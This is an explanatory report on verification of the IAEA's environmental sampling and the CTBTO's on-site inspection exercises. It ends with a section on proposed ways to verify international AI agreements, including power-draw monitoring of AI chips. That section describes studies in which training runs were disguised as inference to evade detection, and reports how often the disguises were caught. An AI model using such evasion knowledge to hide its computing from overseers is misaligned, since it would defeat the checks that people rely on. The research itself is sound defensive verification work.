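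In March Blix answered that IAEA staff had to keep such information confidential unless they needed to report something to the Board. In December 1995 experts from member states reviewed the secretariat's procedures for coding samples and reporting results, and agreed that the procedures protected the samples' anonymity, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1996). Coding probably reduced the risk of identification without removing it, because few countries have enrichment plants and an experienced analyst might guess where an unusual sample came from.

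The possibility of false alarms was harder to dismiss. Russia supported the programme but noted that several of the new methods gave qualitative results, and said the IAEA's conclusions might be subjective without a set procedure for evaluating them. Brazil called sampling potentially one of the most useful tools for finding undeclared activities, but said its results could not be "indisputable proof". Pakistan doubted that findings from the countries that hosted trials would hold in very different places.

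Nuclear companies raised similar objections. An industry paper from one country, which the IAEA Bulletin does not name, called sampling a "method unacceptable for routine use". Its objections were the risk of contamination and doubt that single samples were representative. Bruno Pellaud, the IAEA's head of safeguards, replied that the agency would leave duplicate samples at the facility and draw conclusions only from several samples. He said it would also consult the operator and the government about any inconsistency before raising an alarm.

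Duplicates could be contaminated too, and Pellaud claimed only that the collection procedures limited this possibility.

### The laboratory and the equipment

Staff had to code and divide each sample without adding stray dust. The IAEA's existing laboratory at Seibersdorf handled much larger amounts of nuclear material than these samples contained, so the agency built a separate clean laboratory with filtered air.

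The Office of Technology Assessment put the cost of the laboratory at $3 million, of which the United States paid half. Instruments, including an electron microscope and a mass spectrometer, would cost about $2 million more, paid from the IAEA's regular budget. The United States also lent an expert for two years to help design and build the laboratory. Two professionals and two technicians were enough to run it.

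The laboratory opened in December 1995, but staff could not handle samples until mid-May 1996, and full operation began in July. The IAEA wanted to be able to confirm important results itself, but it still relied on member states for much of the analysis, especially particle analysis.

At first the IAEA certified specialised laboratories in four member states. Contamination in the trials had made certification important. The IAEA developed a procedure for certifying outside laboratories and auditing their quality control, and its analysts checked the laboratories' measurements against known reference materials.

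Inspectors also needed standard equipment. The cotton in the usual swipe kit contained very little uranium of its own, was durable and was easy for laboratories to process.

The IAEA had to change its sampling kit for hot cells, which are heavily shielded chambers where workers handle very radioactive material by remote control, for example to cut up used reactor fuel. The first sampling tool was too large for the air-driven tubes that carry small items in and out of some cells, and it needed a lot of lead shielding for shipment. After advice from a hot-cell operator, the IAEA replaced it with small cellulose wipes in plastic bottles that fitted the tubes. Inspectors then used the new tool in every hot-cell facility they sampled. None of the 12 trials had concentrated on hot cells, which may be why this problem appeared only after regular sampling had begun.

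Training began before the laboratory was ready. A first group of inspectors took a course at Seibersdorf in June 1995, and about 100 had received training by the end of September 1996. Inspectors could learn to take a swipe in a day or two, but it took longer to learn to avoid contamination and record exactly where each sample came from.

The database came last. Analysts needed to combine results from several laboratories and compare them by country, type of facility and year. They began with a simple commercial database program and later moved the data, with difficulty, to a more secure one. The new system started operating only in early 2000, four years after sampling began. It also helped staff draft instructions to laboratories, follow the progress of each analysis and measure laboratories' performance, according to Kuhn and Fischer. Together with standard evaluation reports, it partly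 met Russia's request for a consistent procedure.

### Why baselines came first

The IAEA began by taking swipes at enrichment plants and hot cells, where a state could produce or separate material for a weapon. Inspectors already had access to both and could usually collect the swipes during visits they were making anyway, which kept the extra cost down.

At each facility, the IAEA first established a baseline, a record of the traces already present. Inspectors took swipes where traces of past and current work were most likely to have collected. Analysts compared the results with the state's declared activities, then prepared a report on the facility, including any inconsistencies, for discussion with the state. The IAEA then decided what routine sampling the facility needed.

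Without a baseline, an inspector could easily mistake old traces for new ones. Suppose routine swipes at an enrichment plant contain a little plutonium. If the baseline also contained it and the operator had explained that the plant once processed recycled uranium, as happened at Oak Ridge, the finding is probably harmless. If the baseline contained none, the IAEA has reason to ask what has changed. The Office of Technology Assessment thought baselines would matter most at large research centres, whose ordinary work can leave traces similar to those of weapons production.

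A baseline could also protect a state that had recently begun secret work, if the IAEA accepted traces of that work as old. Comparing the results with the state's declaration reduced this risk, but only if the declaration described the site's history truthfully. The particle-dating method that the IAEA still wanted in 2026 would help separate old work from new.

Covering many facilities early made political sense, because any state whose plant the IAEA sampled first might feel under suspicion. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a list of perhaps 50 important facilities, long enough to avoid charges of discrimination and short enough to manage. The IAEA passed that number within two and a half years.

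### From the first swipes to routine use

The first year was slower than the secretariat had hoped. Inspectors had to put their existing inspections first, which left them less time for training and sampling. Consultations with states took longer than expected because some governments wanted to discuss the plans at several levels. Kuhn and colleagues say sampling began in January 1996, while the IAEA Bulletin dates the first baseline samples to February.

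Results also took time. The clean laboratory could not handle samples until mid-May, so the first swipes probably waited about three months before analysis could begin. In November 1996 the safeguards department was receiving results but only beginning to discuss them with states, and it expected to hold most of these discussions in 1997. Such a delay would matter little for a baseline, but it could matter a great deal if a swipe indicated current production of weapons material.

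Sampling then spread steadily.

| Date | Facilities sampled | Swipe samples collected |
|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | Sites in more than 20 countries | More than 400 |
| June 1998 | More than 65 | More than 1,100 |
| End of 1999 | 81 | Not given |
| Mid-2001 | 104 | About 2,000 |

By mid-2001 inspectors had therefore taken an average of about 19 swipes per facility. They collected roughly 440 samples a year between November 1996 and June 1998 and about 300 a year over the next three years, fewer than the 500 a year that the secretariat had planned for Part 1 alone.

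Part of this gap came from a better technique. Inspectors at first took many samples from single points but later used one sample to cover a larger area. Kuhn and colleagues reported that this saved laboratory work without making the method less sensitive. Part 2's late start also lowered the total. The secretariat had planned for 1,000 samples a year by 1998, but inspectors took their first sample under an additional protocol only in April of that year.

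Sampling as part of routine inspections also began in 1998. By then the network had five laboratories in four member states, with others awaiting certification. In 2001 the IAEA's own laboratory and three others routinely used secondary ion mass spectrometry, in which a beam of ions knocks atoms off a particle and an instrument sorts them by weight. Two more laboratories, which used other sensitive techniques, were close to joining. The network has since grown to 16 laboratories besides the IAEA's own, by Wagman's count. The larger network gives the agency more capacity and more ways to check a disputed result, and makes it less dependent on any one government.

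The additional protocol also expanded where inspectors could take samples. They began to sample uranium mines and locations that held no nuclear material. They could also ask to take samples at a place the state had not declared, if the IAEA specified the location.

### Sampling whole regions

Wide-area environmental sampling, which needs separate approval from the Board, is meant for cases where the IAEA does not know where to look. In March 1995 Blix compared traditional safeguards to a man who looks for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. Swipe sampling improved the search at known facilities, and wide-area sampling was supposed to extend it beyond them.

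Early assessors agreed that such a search would be costly but differed on the best approach. The Office of Technology Assessment expected air monitoring to be very expensive and thought rivers more practical. The support programmes favoured air sampling in their 1999 study. Both may be right, because an air sample can be more informative than a river sample, but a network of air stations costs much more to run.

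If the IAEA monitored 300,000 square kilometres, about the area of Italy, with one air station for every 10,000 square kilometres and changed the filters weekly, the 30 stations would produce 1,560 samples a year. At the mid-1990s average price of $2,000 per sample for bulk analysis by mass spectrometry, analysis alone would cost about $3.1 million. That is close to the $3.5 million the IAEA had expected to pay for analysing all 1,000 samples in its worldwide programme. The spacing and timing here are arbitrary, and a real network might need many more stations to catch a short release.

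The 1999 study suggested saving money by first identifying the parts of a region most capable of supporting a secret plant, which would help only if the planners guessed correctly. Kuhn and colleagues note that the study generally assumed no known nuclear facilities were operating in or near the area. In a country with a large nuclear industry, the releases from a small secret plant would have to stand out from those of declared plants, so the method might perform worst in the countries with the most nuclear expertise.

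The IAEA planned air-sampling trials to check the study's assumptions, starting in the United Kingdom in July 2001 and possibly continuing in Russia. Later that year, Kuhn and colleagues reported that a first trial had taken place near reprocessing operations, but its analysis was not yet complete. The IAEA also planned trials near an enrichment plant. Like the trials of 1993 to 1995, these involved plants whose locations were already known.

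The Board does not appear to have approved wide-area sampling by December 2026. Its cost and the weaker evidence for it are likely reasons. When the secretariat proposed routine swipes, it had results from real sites, a price for each type of analysis and inspectors already visiting the buildings. A regional network would have no such visits to build on, and its sponsors could not promise that it would find a small plant.

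### How long adoption took

About seven years passed between the first environmental samples in Iraq and the use of sampling in routine inspections. Some of the work overlapped. For example, construction of the clean laboratory began before the trials ended, and training started in the same month as the Board's second decision. The last two rows of the timeline cover the uses of sampling that needed further permission.

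| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From first use in Iraq to the first field trial | 1991 to September 1993 | About two years |
| Field trials | September 1993 to March 1995 | 18 months |
| From the Board's general endorsement to its decision on Part 1 | March to June 1995 | Three months |
| Preparation for the first baseline samples | June 1995 to January 1996 | Seven months |
| Baseline sampling before routine use began | January 1996 to 1998 | About two years |
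| From the Part 2 proposals to the first sample under an additional protocol | June 1995 to April 1998 | 34 months |
| Wide-area sampling since the Board approved the model protocol | May 1997 to December 2026 | More than 29 years, apparently without approval |

Inspectors began sampling where they already had access seven months after the June 1995 meeting, and under the new authority almost three years after it. They used much the same swipes and laboratories for both, so most of the difference came from negotiating the protocol and waiting for states to accept it. The seven-year total also excludes much of the scientific work, because national laboratories had already developed some of the most sensitive techniques for their own governments' intelligence and defence needs. The IAEA could use these techniques without paying for decades of research.

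## The test-ban treaty organisation's field exercises, 2008 to 2026

Because the CTBTO cannot yet carry out real on-site inspections, it has held three integrated field exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026.

### Why the CTBTO has to rehearse

The test-ban treaty's entry into force has become less likely since the exercise in Jordan. At that time, eight of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty had not done so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in 2023. In a UN General Assembly committee in 2025, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the treaty, according to a briefing by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026).

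According to CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)*, a state would request an inspection based on data from the monitoring network or its own intelligence, and the Executive Council would then have 96 hours to approve or refuse it. Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*, adds that approval would require 30 of the council's 51 votes and that inspectors would have six days to arrive. Mackby had been secretary of the treaty negotiations and watched the Jordan exercise as a technical observer.

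The inspectors would begin with the least intrusive methods, such as flying over the area, and report to the council within 25 days. If the council let them continue, they could use more intrusive methods, such as ground-penetrating radar. The whole inspection could last up to 130 days.

Inspectors would need to hurry because the evidence fades. The cavity left by an underground explosion causes small aftershocks as it collapses, but these soon die away. Radioactive gases may seep up through cracks in the rock, but they decay. Xenon-133, which forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split, loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days. Argon-37 takes 35 days to lose half, by which time only about 1 per cent of the xenon-133 would remain.

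Inspections would be rare, so the treaty provides for a roster of trained people who have other jobs and would come when called. The CTBTO employs no standing team of inspectors. Without exercises, many of the people on the roster would meet and unpack the equipment together for the first time during an international crisis.

### From one technique to a whole inspection

The CTBTO begins by testing individual techniques in the field. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes one such test in late 2025 around the Čachtická cave in western Slovakia. Thirteen experts from seven states, along with six from Slovakia, tried seismic and electrical methods of looking underground. For the first time in preparing for inspections, they also used distributed acoustic sensing, which turns a fibre-optic cable into a long line of vibration sensors. China provided much of the technical support for the acoustic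 sensing.

Build-up exercises then bring together several parts of an inspection. The CTBTO held three in the two years before the exercise in Jordan, and another in Hungary in 2024 before the exercise in Namibia. The exercise in Hungary showed that the field base needed better infrastructure and power distribution. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had received two more sets of generators and five more air-freight units for its equipment.

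The integrated exercise is the last step, and outsiders evaluate it. In Jordan the evaluators wore green and went out with the inspectors, who wore light blue. People in red played the inspected state. A control team kept everyone within the scenario, and a management team ran the exercise.

After an exercise, the secretariat turns the criticism into a plan of work. After the exercise in Jordan, it arranged a two-part workshop, held near Tel Aviv in April 2015 and in Vienna in June, where participants could discuss the equipment, procedures and management. The secretariat was to combine their views with those of the external evaluators in an action plan for the signatory states by the end of 2015. It now tracks each lesson until someone has dealt with it.

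### Kazakhstan, 2008

The first integrated exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had tested hundreds of nuclear weapons. The site had real craters and tunnels, but presumably also old contamination that inspectors could mistake for evidence of a recent test.

The treaty lists 17 inspection techniques. In *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers and Bramnik compare their use in each exercise. Both work in the CTBTO's inspection division but wrote in a personal capacity. They report that inspectors in Kazakhstan fully used only four techniques: position finding, visual observation, still photography and listening for aftershocks with 30 seismic stations. The inspectors made limited use of five others, including ground-penetrating radar and environmental sampling. Specialists also demonstrated how to measure argon-37, which probably explains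 why Mackby counts ten techniques.

The most serious gap was in the search for radioactive gases. The inspectors did not measure radioactive xenon, and the argon measurement was only a demonstration. They could have found a suspicious hill, a tunnel and a cluster of aftershocks, but would have had difficulty showing that a nuclear explosion had taken place, because a mine collapse or a large chemical explosion can also shake the ground.

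Other failings came from borrowed equipment and unfinished procedures. Member states had lent the instruments for measuring gamma radiation, which many radioactive materials emit, but these did not meet the specifications set by the states' own technical working group. The CTBTO had not developed a method for visual observation from the ground, so inspectors had no standard way to decide what to look for or how to record it.

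The United States did not take part because, under President George W. Bush, it stayed out of all the CTBTO's inspection work. The exercise therefore lacked experts from a country with exceptionally long experience of nuclear testing. Some participants in the Jordan exercise also told Mackby that the 2008 scenario had been less plausible and less technically credible than theirs.

While preparing for Jordan, the CTBTO addressed many of these problems. It became able to measure both gases in the field, wrote procedures for observation on the ground, and improved its field communications and its support centre in Vienna. It also developed containers that could go straight onto a cargo plane, and field teams could run some equipment from inside them without unpacking it.

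### Jordan, 2014: the invented dispute

Senior experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the scenario for the second exercise. They examined 150 possible locations, looking for places where inspectors would have reason to use many techniques.

In the exercise scenario, the country of Alluvia accused its neighbour Maridia of a secret nuclear test. Early on 28 October, monitoring stations had recorded a magnitude 4 event that did not look like an earthquake. They later detected xenon-133 coming from Maridia, as did Alluvia's own station. Maridia answered that three tectonic plates met in the region and earthquakes were common. It blamed the xenon on a medical isotope factory southwest of the country.

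Both explanations were reasonable, because the area around the Dead Sea has earthquakes and factories of this kind release the same gas as a nuclear explosion. Inspectors therefore had to find evidence on the ground that neither explanation could account for.

The designers set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals. They also injected radioactive gases into some of the inspectors' samples before the laboratory analysed them. Only the control team knew the full scenario.

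The mock Executive Council approved the inspection on 3 November. Staff in Vienna checked 431 pieces of equipment, packed them and sent them to Jordan within the six days. According to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), the equipment weighed 150 tonnes and the exercise had taken four years to prepare. More than 200 experts took part, including 40 inspectors.

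The team set up its base in a car park above the Dead Sea, with offices in inflatable tents and laboratories in cargo containers. People worked 12 to 14 hours a day, partly because the planners had compressed the inspection into 30 days. The first phase, which can last 25 days under the treaty, had to fit into ten.

### Searching 1,000 square kilometres

Inspectors first flew over the whole area in helicopters with handheld cameras. They looked for fresh landslides, scraped earth, new roads and roads that led nowhere, and compared what they saw with satellite images. Other teams drove through the area to observe it and measure radiation. They also placed seismic stations around the estimated location of the event to detect aftershocks. Mackby counted 18 stations, while Summers and Bramnik list a full set of 50.

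By 20 November the inspectors had marked 29 places of interest, which they called polygons, and had begun to rule some out. They collected soil, plants and dust from rocks and vehicle tyres. They split each sample in two, barcoded both halves and gave one to Maridia, so that Maridia could check the results and neither party could easily claim that someone had switched the samples.

Two polygons soon stood out. In polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at a locked door in a hillside, beside newly laid stones. The inspectors suspected a tunnel. Maridia let them draw air from behind the door through a tube. They later measured small changes in gravity on the hill above, because gravity is slightly weaker over a hollow space than over solid rock.

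An inspector nearly caused a diplomatic incident there when the cap of a pipe he was wiping, which stuck out of the ground, came off in his hand. Inspectors were supposed to ask before touching anything, and Maridia's representative threatened to keep the team away from the site. The inspector explained that the hinge was already broken.

Polygon 29 was an old quarry. Inspectors saw cracked buildings, freshly ploughed land and a pipe containing wires that could have led to underground instruments. Satellite images showed that someone had improved the road since September. Maridia then cited security risks and declared part of the area off limits, which the treaty allows for up to four square kilometres.

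The inspectors wanted to bring large machines to both polygons to make holes up to about five metres deep. Maridia's representative said permission would normally take three weeks, but he managed to delay the machines by only a few days, and they arrived on 26 November. At the quarry, inspectors put tubes into the new holes and overnight drew air from the soil into a large balloon. They then compressed the air into a tank and took it to the laboratory at the base.

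By 2 December, 35 days after the supposed explosion, the laboratory had found xenon in several samples from the quarry. The team eventually reported the radioactive gases xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37. The argon was weaker evidence because limestone is rich in calcium, which neutrons turn into argon-37, so a limestone quarry may contain some naturally. Maridia attributed traces of radioactive iodine to a spill during a groundwater study, but could not easily explain the xenon.

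The two teams signed and exchanged a document of preliminary findings on 6 December. Experts privately said that the evidence pointed to a nuclear explosion in polygon 29, but the inspectors made no formal accusation. The treaty leaves that judgment to the member states.

### The faults, the cost and the missing techniques

John Walker, who led the evaluation, said in a preliminary assessment that the Jordan exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and clearly improved on the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan. Inter Press Service's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014) quotes MacLeod comparing the 2008 exercise to a drive around the block and the Jordan exercise to driving on the Autobahn.

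Experts who spoke to Mackby were positive too, but they listed many faults:

- Inspectors missed some obvious signs and took longer than expected to find the iodine at the quarry.
- They took too few samples.
- They sometimes underestimated travel times, or visited places that a closer look at existing data would have ruled out.
- A high-resolution camera failed on the first overflight, some radiation detectors malfunctioned, and other breakdowns delayed later flights.

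The experts thought staff should have tested or run the equipment more often while it was in storage in Vienna. The organisation may keep instruments for years without needing them, so it may not learn of a fault until the next exercise.

Peter Sankey, a British scientist who helped write the scenario, wanted the team to upload and process information faster. Delays matter because inspectors planned their work two days ahead, so a late result could not affect the next day's missions, and because the gases keep decaying. Rodents also chewed through cables almost every day, causing some data loss.

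The secretariat spent $10 million on the exercise. The European Union and ten countries gave another $10 million in money, equipment and services. The total may understate the cost, because many participants had regular employers and one inspector said nobody was getting extra pay.

Inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques and left out drilling and resonance seismometry. Drilling means boring into the cavity where an explosion leaves most of its radioactive debris and taking samples. It could provide very strong evidence, but it is slow and expensive, and in Jordan there was no cavity to find. With resonance seismometry, inspectors look for changes that a buried cavity makes to vibrations passing through the ground. Summers and Bramnik note that the CTBTO's action plan had not included it.

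### Twelve years of new equipment

The CTBTO did not hold another integrated exercise until 2026. Its equipment improved unevenly in the meantime, as this selection from Summers and Bramnik's comparison shows.

| Technique | Kazakhstan 2008 | Jordan 2014 | Available for Namibia 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma radiation measurement | Limited | Full | Full |
| Radioactive xenon | Not used | Used, with states' support | Full |
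| Argon-37 | Demonstration only | Used, with states' support | Laboratory analysis away from the site; field system in development |
| Images in several wavelengths, including infrared | Not used | At least partial | Full |
| Active seismic surveys, which send vibrations into the ground | Not used | Partial | Full, with a hired source of vibrations |
| Gravity mapping | Not used | Full | Full |
| Resonance seismometry | Not used | Not used | Partial; no means of processing the data |
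| Drilling | Not used | Not used | A concept only |

Fourteen of the 17 techniques were fully available for Namibia. The argon entry shows the disadvantage of relying on loans. In Jordan the inspectors had what Mackby calls the world's only portable laboratory for analysing argon, but they depended on signatory states for this work. The CTBTO did not sign a contract for its own prototype until late 2024, and the project was still in the design phase a year later.

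Argon-37 would be especially useful late in an inspection, when most of the xenon has gone. Inspectors could send samples to a distant laboratory, but they would then wait longer to learn where to look next.

The CTBTO also improved its equipment for the first overflight, so that up to four inspectors could record observations at the same time, each with its location. Canada agreed to supply two imagers that detect gamma radiation from every direction and show where it is coming from. New software helped the team combine the results of different gas and radiation measurements, addressing the kind of delay Sankey had complained about.

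Experience is also lost during a long gap between exercises, as people retire or change jobs and those who remain forget procedures. By 2025 the CTBTO had 140 people on its roster and 96 more in training, from 74 states. Between October and December everyone on the roster had to pass two timed tests to stay active. Team leaders practised writing reports and negotiating, and 45 experts came in small groups to the CTBTO's centre at Seibersdorf to handle the equipment. Such courses help people retain what they know, but they cannot reproduce field conditions, such as a dispute over a locked door after a 14-hour day.

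### Finding a host

A host country has to offer a large and varied search area, let aircraft fly over it and admit tonnes of scientific equipment through customs. In Jordan the government supplied gendarmes to escort the inspectors, who had to bargain with Bedouin herders and private landowners. The host gains some publicity, and its experts get training, but it has little direct need for the results.

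As the Jordan exercise ended, a representative of South Korea's defence ministry told observers that the country was thinking about hosting the next one. The CTBTO later chose Sri Lanka, which had ratified the treaty in July 2023. In February 2025 Sri Lanka told the CTBTO that it could not host. The annual report gives no reason. The CTBTO, by then three years into an exercise programme planned for 2022 to 2025, had to postpone the main event.

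Namibia had offered in 2022 to host the exercise. The secretariat reviewed the offer and found that the area, facilities and promised support were still suitable. Member states approved negotiations in May 2025, a small delegation travelled to Namibia in June, and Namibia announced in November that it would host. New Era's *Namibia to support global nuclear test verification efforts* (2025) reported that the Cabinet had approved the activities.

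The switch left about 17 months between the decision to negotiate and the exercise. Because it had a second offer, the CTBTO did not have to start a new search, but planners still had to arrange local transport, aircraft and accommodation. The people writing the scenario also had to visit the area in October 2025 before they could choose its sites.

### Namibia, 2026

Summers and Bramnik list four objectives for the third exercise: to test the parts of an inspection together, measure the CTBTO's progress since 2015, check that it had kept its older abilities, and find out what still needed work. The older abilities needed checking because, after such a long gap, the CTBTO could not assume that it could repeat in 2026 what it had done in 2014.

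The inspectors set up their base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. The search area extended from the Khan River and the Khan Mine to the Rössing Mine and the Valencia project, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). It included desert, rocky hills, dry riverbeds and soil naturally rich in uranium.

This was a demanding site. Natural uranium and its decay products emit gamma radiation, so a high reading would not by itself suggest a test. Inspectors would need to identify the substances that a nuclear explosion produces. Mining could also account for tunnels, new roads and blasts that shake the ground, so a real violator might choose to hide a test in a mining area.

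The organisers used fewer physical effects than in Jordan, relying on artificially generated data without explosives, radiation or nuclear material. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described the arrangements to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (Коммерсантъ's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026)). The scenario's writers had placed objects and other physical evidence around the area. Three groups of participants played the inspectors, the inspected state and the countries that had requested the inspection.

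Artificial data is safer than a real signal and easier to explain to residents, whom officials had visited in nearby towns to brief. It can test whether inspectors interpret a reading correctly and send the next team to the right place, but it tests the instruments less thoroughly. If a computer supplies the xenon result, for example, the exercise does not show whether an inspector's faulty seal would have let the gas escape.

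The roughly 250 experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Summers and Bramnik had expected CTBTO staff to make up 32 per cent of the participants, or about 80 people, but the organisation's inspection division had only 33 staff at the end of 2025. The exercise therefore drew on people from much of the secretariat. About 80 ambassadors, officials and other visitors were also due to watch field demonstrations in late October.

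The search was still going on when Kommersant published its interview on 16 November, four days before the planned end. Floyd said the realism was useful because nobody could foresee everything by planning on paper. The CTBTO does not appear to have published any findings by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the inspectors solved the case or which equipment failed. The evaluation of the Jordan exercise took about a year.

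### Money for an inspection that cannot happen

Hartman puts the cost of the Namibian exercise at N$150 million, very roughly $9 million. This may not be comparable with the $20 million for Jordan, because that figure included equipment and services that states contributed.

The CTBTO was short of money as it prepared. Its members approved a budget of $139.3 million for 2026 (at the organisation's fixed exchange rate of one euro to the dollar), the same as in 2025, with no allowance for inflation. Members had also become slower to pay. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had received about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with 93 to 95 per cent a year earlier. Only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full. If total dues equalled the budget, members still owed about $13 million and €9.5 million.

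The organisation has dealt with unpaid dues before. In 2007 the United States lost its vote after running up $38 million in unpaid dues since 2002, according to The Washington Times (2007). Its share was nearly a quarter of a yearly budget of about $100 million, and officials feared that other countries would follow its example. The CTBTO still held its first integrated exercise in 2008, but without American experts and with borrowed instruments that did not meet its specifications.

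Inspections also compete for money with the monitoring network, which runs every day and needs constant repair. When the CTBTO had $26.1 million left over from its 2022–2023 budget, states let it keep $12.4 million. It assigned $9.9 million of this to maintaining the network and most of the rest to training and equipment for national data centres. This is sensible, since a broken station loses data immediately, while an inspection tool may go unused for decades. But it makes the inspection programme depend more on gifts such as Canada's imagers.

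### How an exercise differs from an inspection

The countries that hosted the exercises volunteered, which a real inspected state would not do. Jordan's king was patron of the 2014 exercise, and his government helped the inspectors reach their sites. The dates of the exercise in Namibia were public almost a year in advance, and part of the equipment went by sea. Real inspectors would have six days to reach a country that might be angry, frightened or at war with its accuser.

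The designers also choose places that suit the techniques, so that the inspectors have something to do. The control team can introduce events to speed up or redirect the search. Ward Hawkins, who led the group that wrote the Jordan scenario, said during the exercise that he thought it would show inspectors could catch a violator. An exercise designed with that expectation is weak evidence of how often real inspections would succeed. Lassina Zerbo, who then led the CTBTO, greatly overstated the result when he said that Jordan had shown it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us".

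The exercise's designers had supplied the xenon. A fully contained explosion might release no gas that inspectors could find, though Mackby says this would be unusual. A determined government could also use every delay the treaty allows. Maridia's representatives tried some delaying tactics, but they had only about 25 people and the exercise had to finish on time. In a real dispute, the same argument over drilling permits might have lasted until the xenon was gone.

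The failures in these exercises are better evidence than the successes. If a camera breaks down or a team misjudges the driving time when the host is friendly and everyone has had years to prepare, the same can easily happen in a crisis, because such faults have little to do with whether the explosion is real. The same applies to the missing gas measurements in Kazakhstan, which the CTBTO could identify and largely correct before the exercise in Jordan.

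Exercises can also show how people behave under the treaty's rules, which a trial of a gravity meter would not. As far as Mackby's account shows, the argument over the pipe cap was unscripted, but both teams had to settle it without ending the inspection. The inspectors learned how a small mistake could lose them access to an important site.

The exercises both test the inspection system and advertise it, and these aims can conflict. The CTBTO wants governments to see that inspections would work, partly because it hopes the remaining nine will ratify. An Iranian former diplomat who observed the Jordan exercise said he was "amazed by the level of maturity" of the inspection system. A successful search is more likely to impress diplomats than a failed one, so the organisers have a reason to avoid scenarios that might defeat the inspectors. External evaluators only partly counter this, because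 they assess the scenario they are given.

The CTBTO could usefully add a scenario in which no nuclear test had taken place. The inspectors might find a suspicious tunnel, a mine blast and xenon from an isotope factory, and would have to recognise that they were unrelated. The exercise in Jordan could not measure the risk of a false alarm because its designers had decided in advance that Maridia was guilty. The CTBTO could also call up part of its roster without warning to see how many people and working instruments were ready to leave within six days. This would cost much less than an integrated exercise.

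## Methods for verifying AI agreements and how far they have been tested

Seismologists spent decades testing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban before states agreed on one. A much smaller group of researchers is now working on ways to verify AI agreements. They are studying four main methods: measuring a data centre's power use or network traffic, building secure mechanisms into chips, re-running a sample of computations, and having a trusted AI system inspect secret records. They have tested parts of some of these methods on real chips, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published results from a trial at a working data centre.

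### What an agreement might limit

Developers use AI chips mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. An agreement might restrict training but not inference, so that people could keep using existing models while developers slowed their work on more powerful ones.

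An agreement could cap the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States required developers to report runs of more than 10^26 operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second in a common number format (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take just over a year to reach the American threshold.

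States might instead limit total computing power, counted in chip-hours, or certain kinds of automated research. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed setting risk thresholds for AI systems that carry out AI research. If a system crossed a threshold, governments would encourage companies to move staff and chips to safer work. Other rules might ban using AI for dangerous virology or forbid anyone to run a particular model.

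These limits require different evidence. To enforce a cap on training, a verifier has to know whether chips are training and how much computing they have done. For a cap on total computing power, counting the chips and the hours they run might be enough. A rule about research is harder to check because a permitted experiment and a forbidden one may use the same model on the same chips. The verifier therefore has to learn what the work was about. IFP suspects that one such rule, which would allow a form of training only when its purpose is to make AI safer, may be impossible to verify even in principle.

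Operators would have good reasons to refuse inspectors free access. A data centre holds model weights, software, training data and customers' conversations, and may also do military work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford University's AI governance initiative, July 2025) assumes that an agreement might have to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. Managed access, which protects a state's secrets during nuclear inspections, would help less in a data centre, because an inspector who can read a computer's memory may be able to copy everything in it. Researchers therefore want to give the verifier a narrow answer, such as "no training took place", without revealing the data behind it.

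All four methods apply only to data centres the verifier knows about. IFP would leave the search for secret ones to intelligence agencies, which would use satellite images, intercepted communications and records of chip sales.

### Metering power and network traffic

Large training runs draw power in a regular cycle. The chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Inference depends on when requests arrive, so its power use has no such steady rhythm. A verifier could use the difference in five steps:

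1. A technician clamps a sensor around a power cable, where the operator cannot tamper with it.
2. The sensor records how the current changes.
3. Software measures features of the recording, such as how strongly the current fluctuates at each frequency.
4. The software compares these features with recordings of known work.
5. The verifier receives only the result, for example that the chips were probably training.

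*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested this on one NVIDIA H200, a newer data-centre chip. The study used 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available AI models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Its software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. In each test, the software learned from three of the disguises and had to recognise the fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the hardest one only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, until the researchers added a rule to detect the moment when training updates the weights. This raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per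 cent, so a cheating operator would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time.

Software that learns from examples of cheating may miss a disguise its makers did not think of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore tried a monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an H200 GPU. On the test day he hid 188 short periods of training among permitted inference, and the monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

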